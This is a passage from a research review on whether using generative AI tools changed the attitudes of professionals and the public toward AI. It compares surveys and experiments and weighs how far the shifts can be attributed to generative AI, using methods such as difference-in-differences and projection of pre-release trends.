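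Neither comparison establishes whether using ChatGPT changed people's views. The totals do not account for differences in age and education, and the adjusted results leave out other influences, such as occupation, interest in technology or exposure to news about AI. Education was strongly associated with changes of view. Among unsure people, the odds of becoming favourable were about eight times as high for those with more than 15 years of education as for those with under ten. The survey also did not record when people first used ChatGPT, so some may have become favourable to AI before trying it.

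Self-selection occurs at work too. For *The Adoption of ChatGPT*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) invited 100,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including teachers, journalists, lawyers and software developers, to take a survey between November 2023 and January 2024. About half of those who answered had used ChatGPT. Women were 20 percentage points less likely to have used it than men in the same occupation, and the likelihood was one percentage point lower for each additional year of age. Users had also earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT existed, according to tax and employment records.

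Workers who had used ChatGPT also tended to think it saved more time. They may have learned this from experience, or they may have tried ChatGPT because they expected it to save time. Radiologists who used AI were, if anything, more hopeful about jobs, but this finding is ambiguous in the same way.

### What might carry over to professionals?

The Danish users resemble professionals in one respect, since 54% had more than 15 years of education. But most respondents were near or past retirement age, and about half had diabetes. They judged AI in healthcare mainly as patients, and those who had used a general chatbot may never have asked it about health. A doctor or lawyer who tries ChatGPT on familiar work can more easily notice its mistakes, so the experience could be more persuasive or more disappointing.

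The drop in uncertainty is the finding most likely to carry over, because it does not depend on whether the experience is good or bad. Isaksen and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which emergency radiology staff became less uncertain about AI, and saw more benefit in it, after their hospital introduced it. They also cite a study of patients with urinary stones whose attitudes worsened after they read explanations written by ChatGPT. People's opinions of AI after using it probably depend on the tool and the task.

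### Eight weeks with Copilot

*Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) offers a more direct test of professional experience. The study followed office workers at North Carolina's Department of Transportation through a 2025 trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds an LLM to programs such as Word, Outlook and Excel. All 175 participants answered a survey before receiving training or access, and 133 answered another in the eighth week. The researchers removed nine people who had given the same answer to all 16 questions in at least one survey, leaving 124.

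At the start, 81% had little or no experience with Copilot. The table shows their average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral.

| Rating of Copilot | Before | After eight weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3.85 | 3.62 | −0.23 |
| Ease of use | 3.60 | 3.69 | +0.09 |
| Intention to use it | 3.80 | 3.88 | +0.08 |
| Trust | 3.20 | 3.24 | +0.04 |

Only the fall in usefulness was statistically significant. Staff still rated Copilot as useful on average, and they intended to use it as much as before.

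In the first survey, staff rated whether Copilot would help them work faster, and in the second, whether it had. The fall is therefore the difference between what they expected of Copilot and what they experienced. Someone could be disappointed by eight weeks with Copilot and still expect as much of AI in the long run as before. The department's rules may also have limited how useful Copilot could be. For example, staff had to keep confidential information out of it and check its output before relying on it for engineering decisions.

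The study had no comparison group of colleagues without Copilot, so the researchers cannot separate the effect of using it from the effect of the training, which began with a compulsory course of one to two hours and continued every week. News about AI during those two months could also have affected the ratings.

Shoghli and colleagues sorted staff by their initial ratings into 35 "Skeptics", 70 "Cautiously Positive" users and 19 "Champions". After the trial, 40% of the Skeptics had moved up to the middle group, while 68% of the Champions had moved down. The researchers interpret this as people adjusting their expectations and converging on a moderate view.

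Some of this movement would happen even if Copilot had no effect, because people who give extreme answers once tend to give less extreme ones the next time (regression to the mean). Skeptics who changed groups could also only move up, and Champions could only move down. If views had really converged, the ratings should have become less spread out, but their standard deviation barely changed, going from 0.71 to 0.73 for usefulness and from 0.77 to 0.74 for trust. The middle group gained 25 people and lost 17.

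But regression to the mean probably doesn't explain all of the Champions' disappointment. Their average usefulness rating fell from 4.75 to 3.95, while the Skeptics' average stayed at 3.05. If regression to the mean were the only cause, the Skeptics' average should have risen.

The trial gives better evidence that staff changed their minds about particular risks and tasks. The share concerned about accuracy fell from about 74% to 44%, and the share concerned about privacy and data fell from 56% to 23%. Concern about jobs and skills rose from about 18% to 44%. Before the trial, about 73% expected to use Copilot for data and charts, but only 43% reported doing so. About 89% expected to use it for summarising, and 92% did. People's tendency to plan more than they do would not explain why use fell short of expectations for data and charts but not for summarising.

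A much smaller study found similarly mixed results. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, questioned students before and after they wrote research proposals in teams. Those who worked with generative AI found it more helpful but less time-saving than they had expected, and they became slightly less confident about using it in research. Only 19 students were assigned to work with AI, so these results add little evidence.

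### Telling tax advisers about automation

Random assignment can overcome self-selection. If researchers decide by lottery who receives something, the groups should be alike on average in everything else, including enthusiasm for AI. Any later difference too large to be due to chance must then come from what one group received.

In *Beliefs about Bots*, Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) used this method with 1,736 German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025. The advisers first estimated what share of the core tasks in four occupations could be automated. The researchers then randomly divided them into four groups. Three groups saw their own estimates beside those of a government research institute, for two or all four of the occupations. The control group saw only its own estimates.

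According to the institute, computers could already do 100% of a tax clerk's core tasks, 80% of a certified tax assistant's, 62% of a tax adviser's and 57% of an auditor's. Nearly all the advisers had given lower figures. Those who saw all four official estimates raised their own by an average of 13 percentage points for clerks and nine for advisers.

The table shows the estimated effect on their plans of changing their beliefs by the average amount.

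| Outcome | Control group | Effect in points |
|---|---|---|
| Expected dismissals, as a share of staff | 23.1% | None detected |
| Expected hiring, as a share of staff | 13.6% | None detected |
| Expected revenue growth | 12.2% | +1.6 |
| Expected profit growth | 10.4% | +2.6 |
| Expected wage growth | 6.3% | +0.3 |
| Planned to adopt AI | 71.2% | +9.4 |
| Saw automation as an opportunity | 71.7% | +5.4 |

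Learning that computers could do more of their firms' work made the advisers more favourable to automation. They expected to earn more from it, but not to cut staff or share much of the gain with employees through wages. One reason may be that qualified staff were scarce. German law also fixes the price of many tax services, so firms would gain from automation mainly by serving more clients.

Brüll and colleagues also checked whether firms advertised jobs in the months after the survey. They found no effect, but their claim that the result rules out even moderate effects is too strong. Only 1.3% of control firms posted a vacancy, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.19 percentage points to a rise of 0.50, which would be more than a third of the rate among control firms.

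The experiment shows that information can change expectations, but it doesn't show what using generative AI does, because nobody received an AI tool. The official figures covered any task that a computer could carry out, not just those generative AI could do, and ordinary accounting software already supported much of a tax clerk's work. The advisers gave their new answers soon after seeing the figures, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but the respondents may not be typical of their profession, because fewer than 3% of the tax advisers on the mailing list ended up in the analysis.

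Plans to adopt AI may not lead to use either. Humlum and Vestergaard randomly chose some of the Danish workers they surveyed to see expert estimates of how much time ChatGPT could save in their jobs. The information closed 15% of the gap between the workers' estimates and the experts', and the effect was still there two weeks later. Yet those workers were no more likely than the others to have used ChatGPT in the meantime. Two weeks is a short time to change a working habit, and many workers said they needed training or that their employers restricted its use.

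### Randomly assigning ChatGPT itself

The best test is to randomly assign use of the tool. Noy and Zhang did this in January and February 2023 with 453 graduates working in jobs such as marketing, consulting and human resources (*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*). Each completed two writing tasks. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, and 80% of that group used it for the second task. The others signed up for an unrelated document editor, so that both groups spent time creating an account.

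Immediately after the tasks, the ChatGPT group was more concerned and more excited than the control group about what AI would do to their occupations. They were also more optimistic overall, by 0.2 standard deviations, a small effect. All these differences had disappeared two weeks later and were still absent after two months. A difference in use remained after two months, when 42% of the ChatGPT group had used ChatGPT at work in the past week, compared with 27% of the control group.

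The first group's feelings may have faded, or the control group may have caught up. ChatGPT was constantly in the news that spring, and more of the control group were using it each time the researchers asked. The sample was also small enough that the researchers could have missed a lasting difference of less than about 0.2 standard deviations. Participants had used an early version of ChatGPT for a short exercise that suited it well, so an experiment with the agents of 2026 might give a different result.

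### More favourable, more wary or more definite?

The evidence best supports the idea that using generative AI makes people's views of AI more definite. In the Danish panel, ChatGPT users were less likely than non-users to become unsure, whichever view they had held in 2022. The transport staff could not answer "don't know" in their surveys, but after eight weeks they distinguished more sharply between the tasks Copilot suited and those it didn't. Self-selection could explain part of the Danish result, and nobody has tested the effect of use by randomly assigning the tool to people who were unsure.

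Much less evidence supports the claim that using AI makes people more favourable towards it. That evidence comes mainly from the unsure Danes, among whom self-selection is hard to rule out, and from a brief rise in optimism in the American experiment. The tax advisers became more favourable because of what they read, not because they used AI. Their response makes it more plausible that lawyers raised their expectations of AI in 2023 before their firms had adopted it.

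Experience did not make people more wary in general, either. The transport staff worried less about accuracy and privacy but more about jobs and skills, and the American professionals became both more excited and more concerned. A survey with a single question about overall opinion could miss these changes because they would cancel out.

If using AI mainly reduces uncertainty, it can make a profession look more divided than it is. When people stop answering "don't know", the shares of hopeful and worried people can both rise, even if nobody who already had an opinion has changed it.

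## How much of the change can be credited to generative AI?

Generative AI is the most likely cause of the abrupt changes of opinion in 2023, but nobody can reliably estimate its share of the slower changes among surgeons and radiologists. Other things happened in the same years, and people may have changed what they meant by "AI" or how they judged their own knowledge. Some of these influences make the effect of generative AI look larger than it was, and others smaller. The general public also became much more worried about AI in 2023, so some of what looks like a change within a profession may be part of a wider change in public opinion.

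### What else happened in the same years?

The Covid-19 pandemic moved a lot of work online shortly before ChatGPT appeared. In the 2024 European radiology survey by Zanardo and colleagues, 59.6% of respondents thought the pandemic had sped up AI research in medical imaging, 17.8% thought it had not and 22.6% were unsure. These are opinions about research, so they don't show that the pandemic changed radiologists' own use of AI. If it did, comparing 2018 with 2024 makes the effect of generative AI look too large, because the whole pandemic fell between the two surveys. The comparison of surgeons has less of this problem because their first survey took place in 2021, a year into the pandemic.

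Specialist AI devices also won approval and spread, which would raise use and bring forecasts forward even without chatbots. By early 2024, 73.6% of the radiology respondents had used some AI tool, while only 26.4% used LLMs in their practice. Of the 421 who had used AI tools, 53% were satisfied with them, 34% were neutral and 12% were dissatisfied. Specialist software probably influenced most radiologists more than ChatGPT did, and their mixed experience of it could lower some expectations and raise others.

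New laws could also have made professionals more aware of AI and more worried about it. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and the European Parliament approved it in 2024. Few radiologists seem to have followed the details of regulation. Only 19.2% of respondents, and 28.8% of those using AI in clinical practice, said they were familiar with the medical device rules for the AI tools they used. Yet 43.7% named legal issues as a main barrier to adopting AI, so the law may have affected radiologists mostly by making them vaguely uneasy.

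President Biden's executive order on AI can't explain the pessimism of US local officials, because he issued it in October 2023, several months after their second survey. State legislators introduced 191 bills on AI during 2023, a 440% increase on the year before, and officials could have heard about those introduced before the survey. But Hatz and colleagues note that many analysts attribute this surge to ChatGPT. If those analysts are right, any worry the bills caused is part of the effect of generative AI.

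News about other subjects can also affect how people answer questions about AI. *Public attitudes to data and AI*, a British government survey by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, asked people who remembered a recent news story about data whether it had portrayed data use negatively. The share who said yes rose from 37% in late 2021 to 53% in mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, and to 65% in August 2023. Two data breaches, including one at the Police Service of Northern Ireland, were widely reported while the 2023 survey was running. Reading about them may also have made people more pessimistic about AI, which would make generative AI's effect on pessimism look larger than it was.

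The image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion opened to the public in the summer of 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Surveys from the second half of that year may already reflect a little of generative AI's effect, which would make the later change look smaller than it was.

### What did people picture when they read "AI"?

When asked about AI, professionals who used to picture a robot or scan-reading software may now picture a chatbot. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* (2023) suggested that ChatGPT was changing the stereotype of what computers can do at work, from warehouse robots to programs that write text and code.

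Survey answers can therefore stay the same while the fears behind them change. About 14% of surgeons worried about losing jobs to AI in both 2021 and 2024. If they were thinking of surgical robots in 2021 and chatbots in 2024, their fear of robots could have fallen while a fear of chatbots replaced it.

Survey answers can also change because people picture something different when they hear "AI", even if their expectations stay the same. Suppose a surgeon has always thought that useful writing software was close and that operating robots were decades away. This surgeon might say no when asked whether AI will soon be part of surgery if they picture a robot, but yes if they picture a chatbot that writes up operations. For questions about use, the wider meaning of "AI" almost certainly raises the later figure, because more software now counts as AI.

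A wording change in an American survey gives a rough idea of how much definitions matter. In November 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) described AI to respondents as computer programs that learn human tasks, such as recognising speech or pictures, and asked whether the growing use of these programs made them feel more excited or more concerned. In December 2022, it asked about AI without the description. The share who were more concerned than excited went from 37% to 38%, so removing the definition seems to have made little difference, unless some other change cancelled out its effect. Concern then rose by 14 points in less than eight months, with no change in the wording. Part of that rise could still come from people picturing something new when asked about AI.

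Asking about particular tasks reduces the problem. "Drafting a letter" meant the same in 2021 as in 2024, whatever software people had in mind.

### Do people rate themselves lower as they learn more?

Learning about a subject can lower people's opinion of their own knowledge by showing them how much there is to know. A surgeon who claimed moderate familiarity with AI in 2021 might claim only a little in 2024, after reading about LLMs and failing to understand the explanation. This would hide a gain in knowledge, and could partly explain why surgeons' reported familiarity with AI did not rise. Using a chatbot may have the opposite effect, since people can mistake ease of use for understanding.

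The upward push seems to have been stronger among the general public. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that self-reported understanding of AI rose in Britain between mid-2022 and August 2023, when 66% said they could at least partly explain what AI is. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026.

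International surveys by the polling company Ipsos suggest that the gain was shallow. The share of people claiming a good understanding of AI rose from 64% to 67% between late 2021 and mid-2023, but the share who knew which products use AI hardly changed. Ipsos concluded in *AI is making the world more nervous* (2023) that consumers had not become more aware of AI's role in everyday technologies. However, companies were adding AI to more products, so people may have had to learn about new uses for that share to stay level.

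A change in how professionals rate their own knowledge can also distort comparisons between groups. According to GovAI's review of opinion research, *What does the public think about AI*, people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can be more concerned about certain risks. If professionals judge themselves more strictly, fewer will claim advanced knowledge, and those who still do will be more expert on average. The "advanced" group could then look more optimistic than before even if nobody in the profession had changed their mind. Giving respondents the same short factual test in each survey would avoid this, but the main surveys of professionals relied on self-rating.

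### Has it become more or less respectable to welcome AI?

People sometimes give the answer that makes them look good, which is called social desirability bias. A doctor might have welcomed AI in 2021 to seem modern, then expressed concern in 2024 to seem responsible. Reported enthusiasm would then fall even if opinions hadn't changed, and a survey would understate any rise in people's hopes that generative AI had caused.

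The bias probably makes growth in use look faster than it was. Someone who used ChatGPT quietly in 2023, when few employers had a policy on it, may have been more willing to admit it in 2026, when most colleagues used it too. Radiologists had a particular reason to keep quiet about using LLMs for diagnosis in early 2024, since no certified product contained one.

The share of Americans under 30 who were more excited than concerned about AI fell from 25% in 2021 to 11% in 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI, concerned* (2026). A junior doctor or new teacher who likes AI is now more likely to have friends who disapprove.

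Anonymous questionnaires reduce the pressure to give an acceptable answer but don't remove it. Researchers could measure that pressure with a list experiment. Half of the respondents, chosen at random, say how many statements on a list are true of them, but not which ones. The other half get the same list plus one sensitive statement, such as "I have used a chatbot against my employer's rules". The difference between the two average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true, without requiring anyone to admit to it.

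### Did professionals move more than everyone else?

Public opinion is a useful comparison because the public lived through the same pandemic, news and change in the meaning of "AI" as professionals. The table combines Pew Research Center's American survey series with Ipsos's international series, as compiled in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by Stanford University's AI institute, HAI.

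| Date | US: more concerned than excited | US: more excited than concerned | International: AI products make me nervous | International: good understanding of AI | International: AI products will profoundly change my daily life in 3–5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | 37% | 18% | 39% | 64% | 60% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | No survey | No survey | No survey |
| Mid-2023 | 52% | 10% | 52% | 67% | 66% |
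| 2024 | 51% | 11% | 50% | 67% | 66% |
| 2025 | 50% | 10% | 52% | 68% | 67% |
| 2026 | 52% | 9% | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Ipsos conducted its first survey in December 2021, although it labels it 2022. The list of countries has changed since then, but this explains little of the jump in nervousness between the first two surveys. Nervousness rose by 12 points in the 24 countries that took part in both, and by 13 points in the overall averages. Stanford HAI describes nervousness as growing because it rose between 2024 and 2025, but this increase only returned it to its 2023 level.

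In both series, worry jumped between the last survey before 2023 and mid-2023, then levelled off. The next table compares this with changes among working people.

| Group | What they thought | Before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | More concerned than excited about AI | 38% (December 2022) | 52% (mid-2023) | +14 |
| American local officials | AI's overall effect by 2100 will be bad | 35% (2022) | 55% (2023) | +20 |
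| American workers with degrees | Worried that technology will make their job obsolete | 8% (2021) | 20% (2023) | +12 |
| European radiology staff | AI will reduce radiologists' jobs | 23% (2018) | 28% (2024) | +5 |
| Surgeons worldwide | Worried about losing jobs to AI | About 14% (2021) | About 14% (2024) | About 0 |

Local officials' views may have changed no more than their voters' did. The 95% interval for the officials' change runs from 14 to 26 points, which just includes the public's 14-point change, and the two groups were asked different questions. Surgeons and radiology staff became less worried about jobs than they would have if they had followed the public mood, possibly because they saw chatbots as little threat to operating or reading scans.

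American doctors offer a closer comparison, since the AMA also asked them whether they felt more excited or more concerned about AI. Between August 2023 and early 2026, the share who were more excited rose by seven points and the share who were more concerned fell by about six. Over nearly the same period, the share of the public who were more excited went from 10% to 9%, and the share who were more concerned was 52% at both the start and the end. The difference cannot be an effect of the initial release, because both comparisons begin nine months after it. But it suggests that something in doctors' own work, such as better tools for paperwork, influenced them separately from the news.

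Expectations about timing also changed more among professionals than among the public. The odds that a lawyer expected AI to become mainstream in the profession within three years rose by a factor of about 2.6 between 2022 and 2023. The odds that a surgeon expected it in surgery within five years rose by about the same factor between 2021 and 2024. The odds that a member of the public expected AI to profoundly change daily life within three to five years rose by a factor of only 1.3. All of these questions asked about a period that moved forward with the survey date, so the moving period alone does not explain why the professionals' answers changed more. Still, a question about one's own field is more specific than one about daily life, and people may revise specific forecasts more readily.

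How much a profession's views seem to have changed also depends on when researchers take their last survey. Gallup found that the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Surveys of teachers in 2023 and 2025 might have shown them becoming more positive about AI, even if they were only following a national trend that reversed a year later.

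Comparing professionals with the public is useful here only when we measure how each group's views changed. In 2024, 73% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of American adults, according to Stanford HAI. That gap doesn't show whether either group has changed its mind.

### Comparing more and less exposed occupations

A stronger study would survey two groups of occupations before and after the release. Generative AI can do much of the work of one group and little of the work of the other. The effect is then estimated with a method called difference-in-differences:

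effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (less exposed after − less exposed before)

Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. In 2021, 30% of copywriters and 20% of plumbers expect AI to change their work.
2. In 2024, 65% of copywriters and 30% of plumbers do.
3. The copywriters' figure has risen by 35 points and the plumbers' by 10.
4. The estimated effect of generative AI is 35 − 10, or 25 points.

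The subtraction removes anything that would have moved both groups by the same amount, such as the pandemic, the news or a change in what is respectable to say. It relies on the two groups changing equally without generative AI, an assumption researchers call parallel trends. An event that affected only copywriters, such as a fall in advertising budgets, would break this assumption. Plumbers also read about ChatGPT, and some use it to write price quotes, so generative AI may have caused part of their 10-point rise. In that case, the 25-point estimate is too low.

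The closest real data come from Gallup, which asked American workers five times between 2017 and 2023 whether they worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete. Axios' *New office lingo* (2023) reports that between 2021 and 2023 this worry rose from 8% to 20% among workers with degrees, and from 22% to 24% among those without. If a degree is treated as a rough sign of exposure to generative AI, worry rose by (20 − 8) − (24 − 22), or 10 points, more among the more exposed workers.

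This estimate is fragile. Gallup (2023) surveyed 491 workers, including 239 with degrees. If the 2021 groups were about the same size, the margin of error on the 10-point estimate is nearly 10 points, and larger after accounting for Gallup's weighting. A degree is also a poor measure of exposure, since it puts surgeons and copywriters in the same group. Workers without degrees differed from one another too. In 2023, 32% of those who had never been to college were worried, compared with 16% of those who had attended without getting a degree.

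Gallup also asked about five other worries, and none rose significantly between 2021 and 2023. Fear of being laid off, for example, only went from 18% to 20%. General anxiety about work is therefore unlikely to explain the increased fear of technology.

Larger surveys lack a measurement from before ChatGPT. Henseke sorted European occupations by their exposure to LLMs, but used only one survey wave. Gallup has four waves of a bigger study of American workers, but the first was in 2023. Frequent AI users in that study were more afraid of losing their jobs, but they had not been chosen at random. In response to a newer Gallup question, 18% of workers said it was at least somewhat likely that technology would eliminate their job within five years, up from 15% in 2025 (Fortune, 2026). These figures can't extend the older series, because thinking you are likely to lose your job is different from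 worrying about it.

### Projecting the trend from before the release

Researchers can also use several surveys from before the release to estimate where opinion was heading. They fit a line to the earlier results, extend it past November 2022 and compare it with what later surveys found:

effect = result after the release − result projected from earlier surveys

Two earlier surveys are enough to draw a trend line, but it takes at least three to check whether the line fits. The method removes the effect of gradual influences, such as improving devices or younger people entering a profession, but it cannot remove the effect of another sudden event in the same months.

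Gallup's question about obsolete jobs has four earlier readings: 13% in 2017, 15% in 2018, 17% in 2019 and 15% in 2021. In 2023 the figure was 22%. The size of the estimated effect depends on how one projects the earlier trend:

- A straight line through all four readings reaches about 17% in 2023, which leaves an effect of 5 points.
- Leaving out 2017, when the wording was slightly different, gives a projection of about 15% and an effect of 7 points.
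- Assuming that there was no trend, only ups and downs around an average of 15%, also gives 7 points.

If Gallup surveyed about 500 workers each time, the margin of error is six or seven points for the two straight lines and about four for the flat average. The rise is therefore clearly more than chance only if we assume that fear of technology was not already growing. That assumption is reasonable, but four small surveys cannot prove it.

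Among professionals, the surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023 come closest to this design, with two measurements before the release. The American Bar Association's yearly survey of lawyers has the most potential, because it covered AI from at least 2019. The European radiology surveys of 2018 and 2022 could also have shown a trend if both had included the same question about use.

The best study would combine both designs by surveying exposed and less exposed occupations several times before the release and several times after it. Researchers can no longer collect answers from before the release, but organisations that already have yearly data could reanalyse them by occupation.

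### The strongest case for generative AI

None of the rival explanations predicts such a sudden change in 2023. The share of Americans concerned about AI rose by one percentage point in the 13 months to December 2022 and by 14 points in the next eight months, then stayed between 50% and 52% for three years. AI researchers' forecasts of human-level machines also changed much faster after the release than before it. The pandemic came too early to explain these changes, and medical devices spread too gradually.

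The changes also appeared in groups as varied as the public, local officials, lawyers and AI researchers. Different organisations surveyed these groups, each with its own wording and sampling. A flaw in one survey could explain one result, but it is hard to think of a flaw that would produce all of them at the same time.

Surgeons' growing interest in AI for paperwork points to generative AI in particular. The difference-in-differences method can compare tasks as well as occupations. Between 2021 and 2024, the change in surgeons' interest in administrative AI was 1.03 points higher, on a six-point scale, than the change in their interest in automated surgery. In each survey, the same surgeons rated both applications, so the gap is hard to explain by more enthusiastic respondents or a wish to sound modern. But the estimate depends on the comparison, and falls to 0.36 when automated surgery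 is replaced with AI that helps surgeons see better.

American workers fit the same pattern. Before ChatGPT, those with degrees were much less afraid of technology than those without. By 2023 the gap had almost closed, as one would expect if people had stopped thinking that automation affects only manual work.

### The strongest case for doubt

The best evidence of a sudden change concerns the public, local officials and AI researchers. Surgeons and radiologists were surveyed years apart, so nobody knows whether their views changed suddenly in 2023 or gradually. Where a trend is visible, it is not always evidence that generative AI made a difference. Radiologists' use of AI, for example, was already growing before ChatGPT and did not clearly speed up afterwards.

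The timing also fits poorly for American doctors. Excluding those who were unsure what their practice offered, the AMA's figures show that use of AI grew fastest after autumn 2024, about two years after ChatGPT's release. Better models, products built into medical records systems and encouragement from employers could all have contributed. Many of these products use generative AI, so it may still be the main cause, but through several years of development and marketing rather than the arrival of ChatGPT.

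The effect of the technology is also difficult to separate from the effect of what people said about it. When Pew Research Center surveyed Americans in mid-December 2022, ChatGPT had been available for two weeks and more than a million people had tried it, yet concern about AI had barely changed. Concern rose over the following months, as more chatbots appeared and prominent people warned that AI could threaten humanity. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found that many Britons recognised such existential risks by August 2023, and it thought the recent attention to those risks was probably the reason. ChatGPT helped create an audience for the warnings, but if they had received less publicity, the public and local officials might have been much less worried.

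Even the argument from paperwork has a counterexample. Respondents to the European radiology surveys were no more likely to pick structured reporting as a leading use of AI in 2024 than in 2018. Researchers could guard against noticing only the answers that fit the theory, as the surgeons' do, by stating before the next survey which tasks they expect to change.
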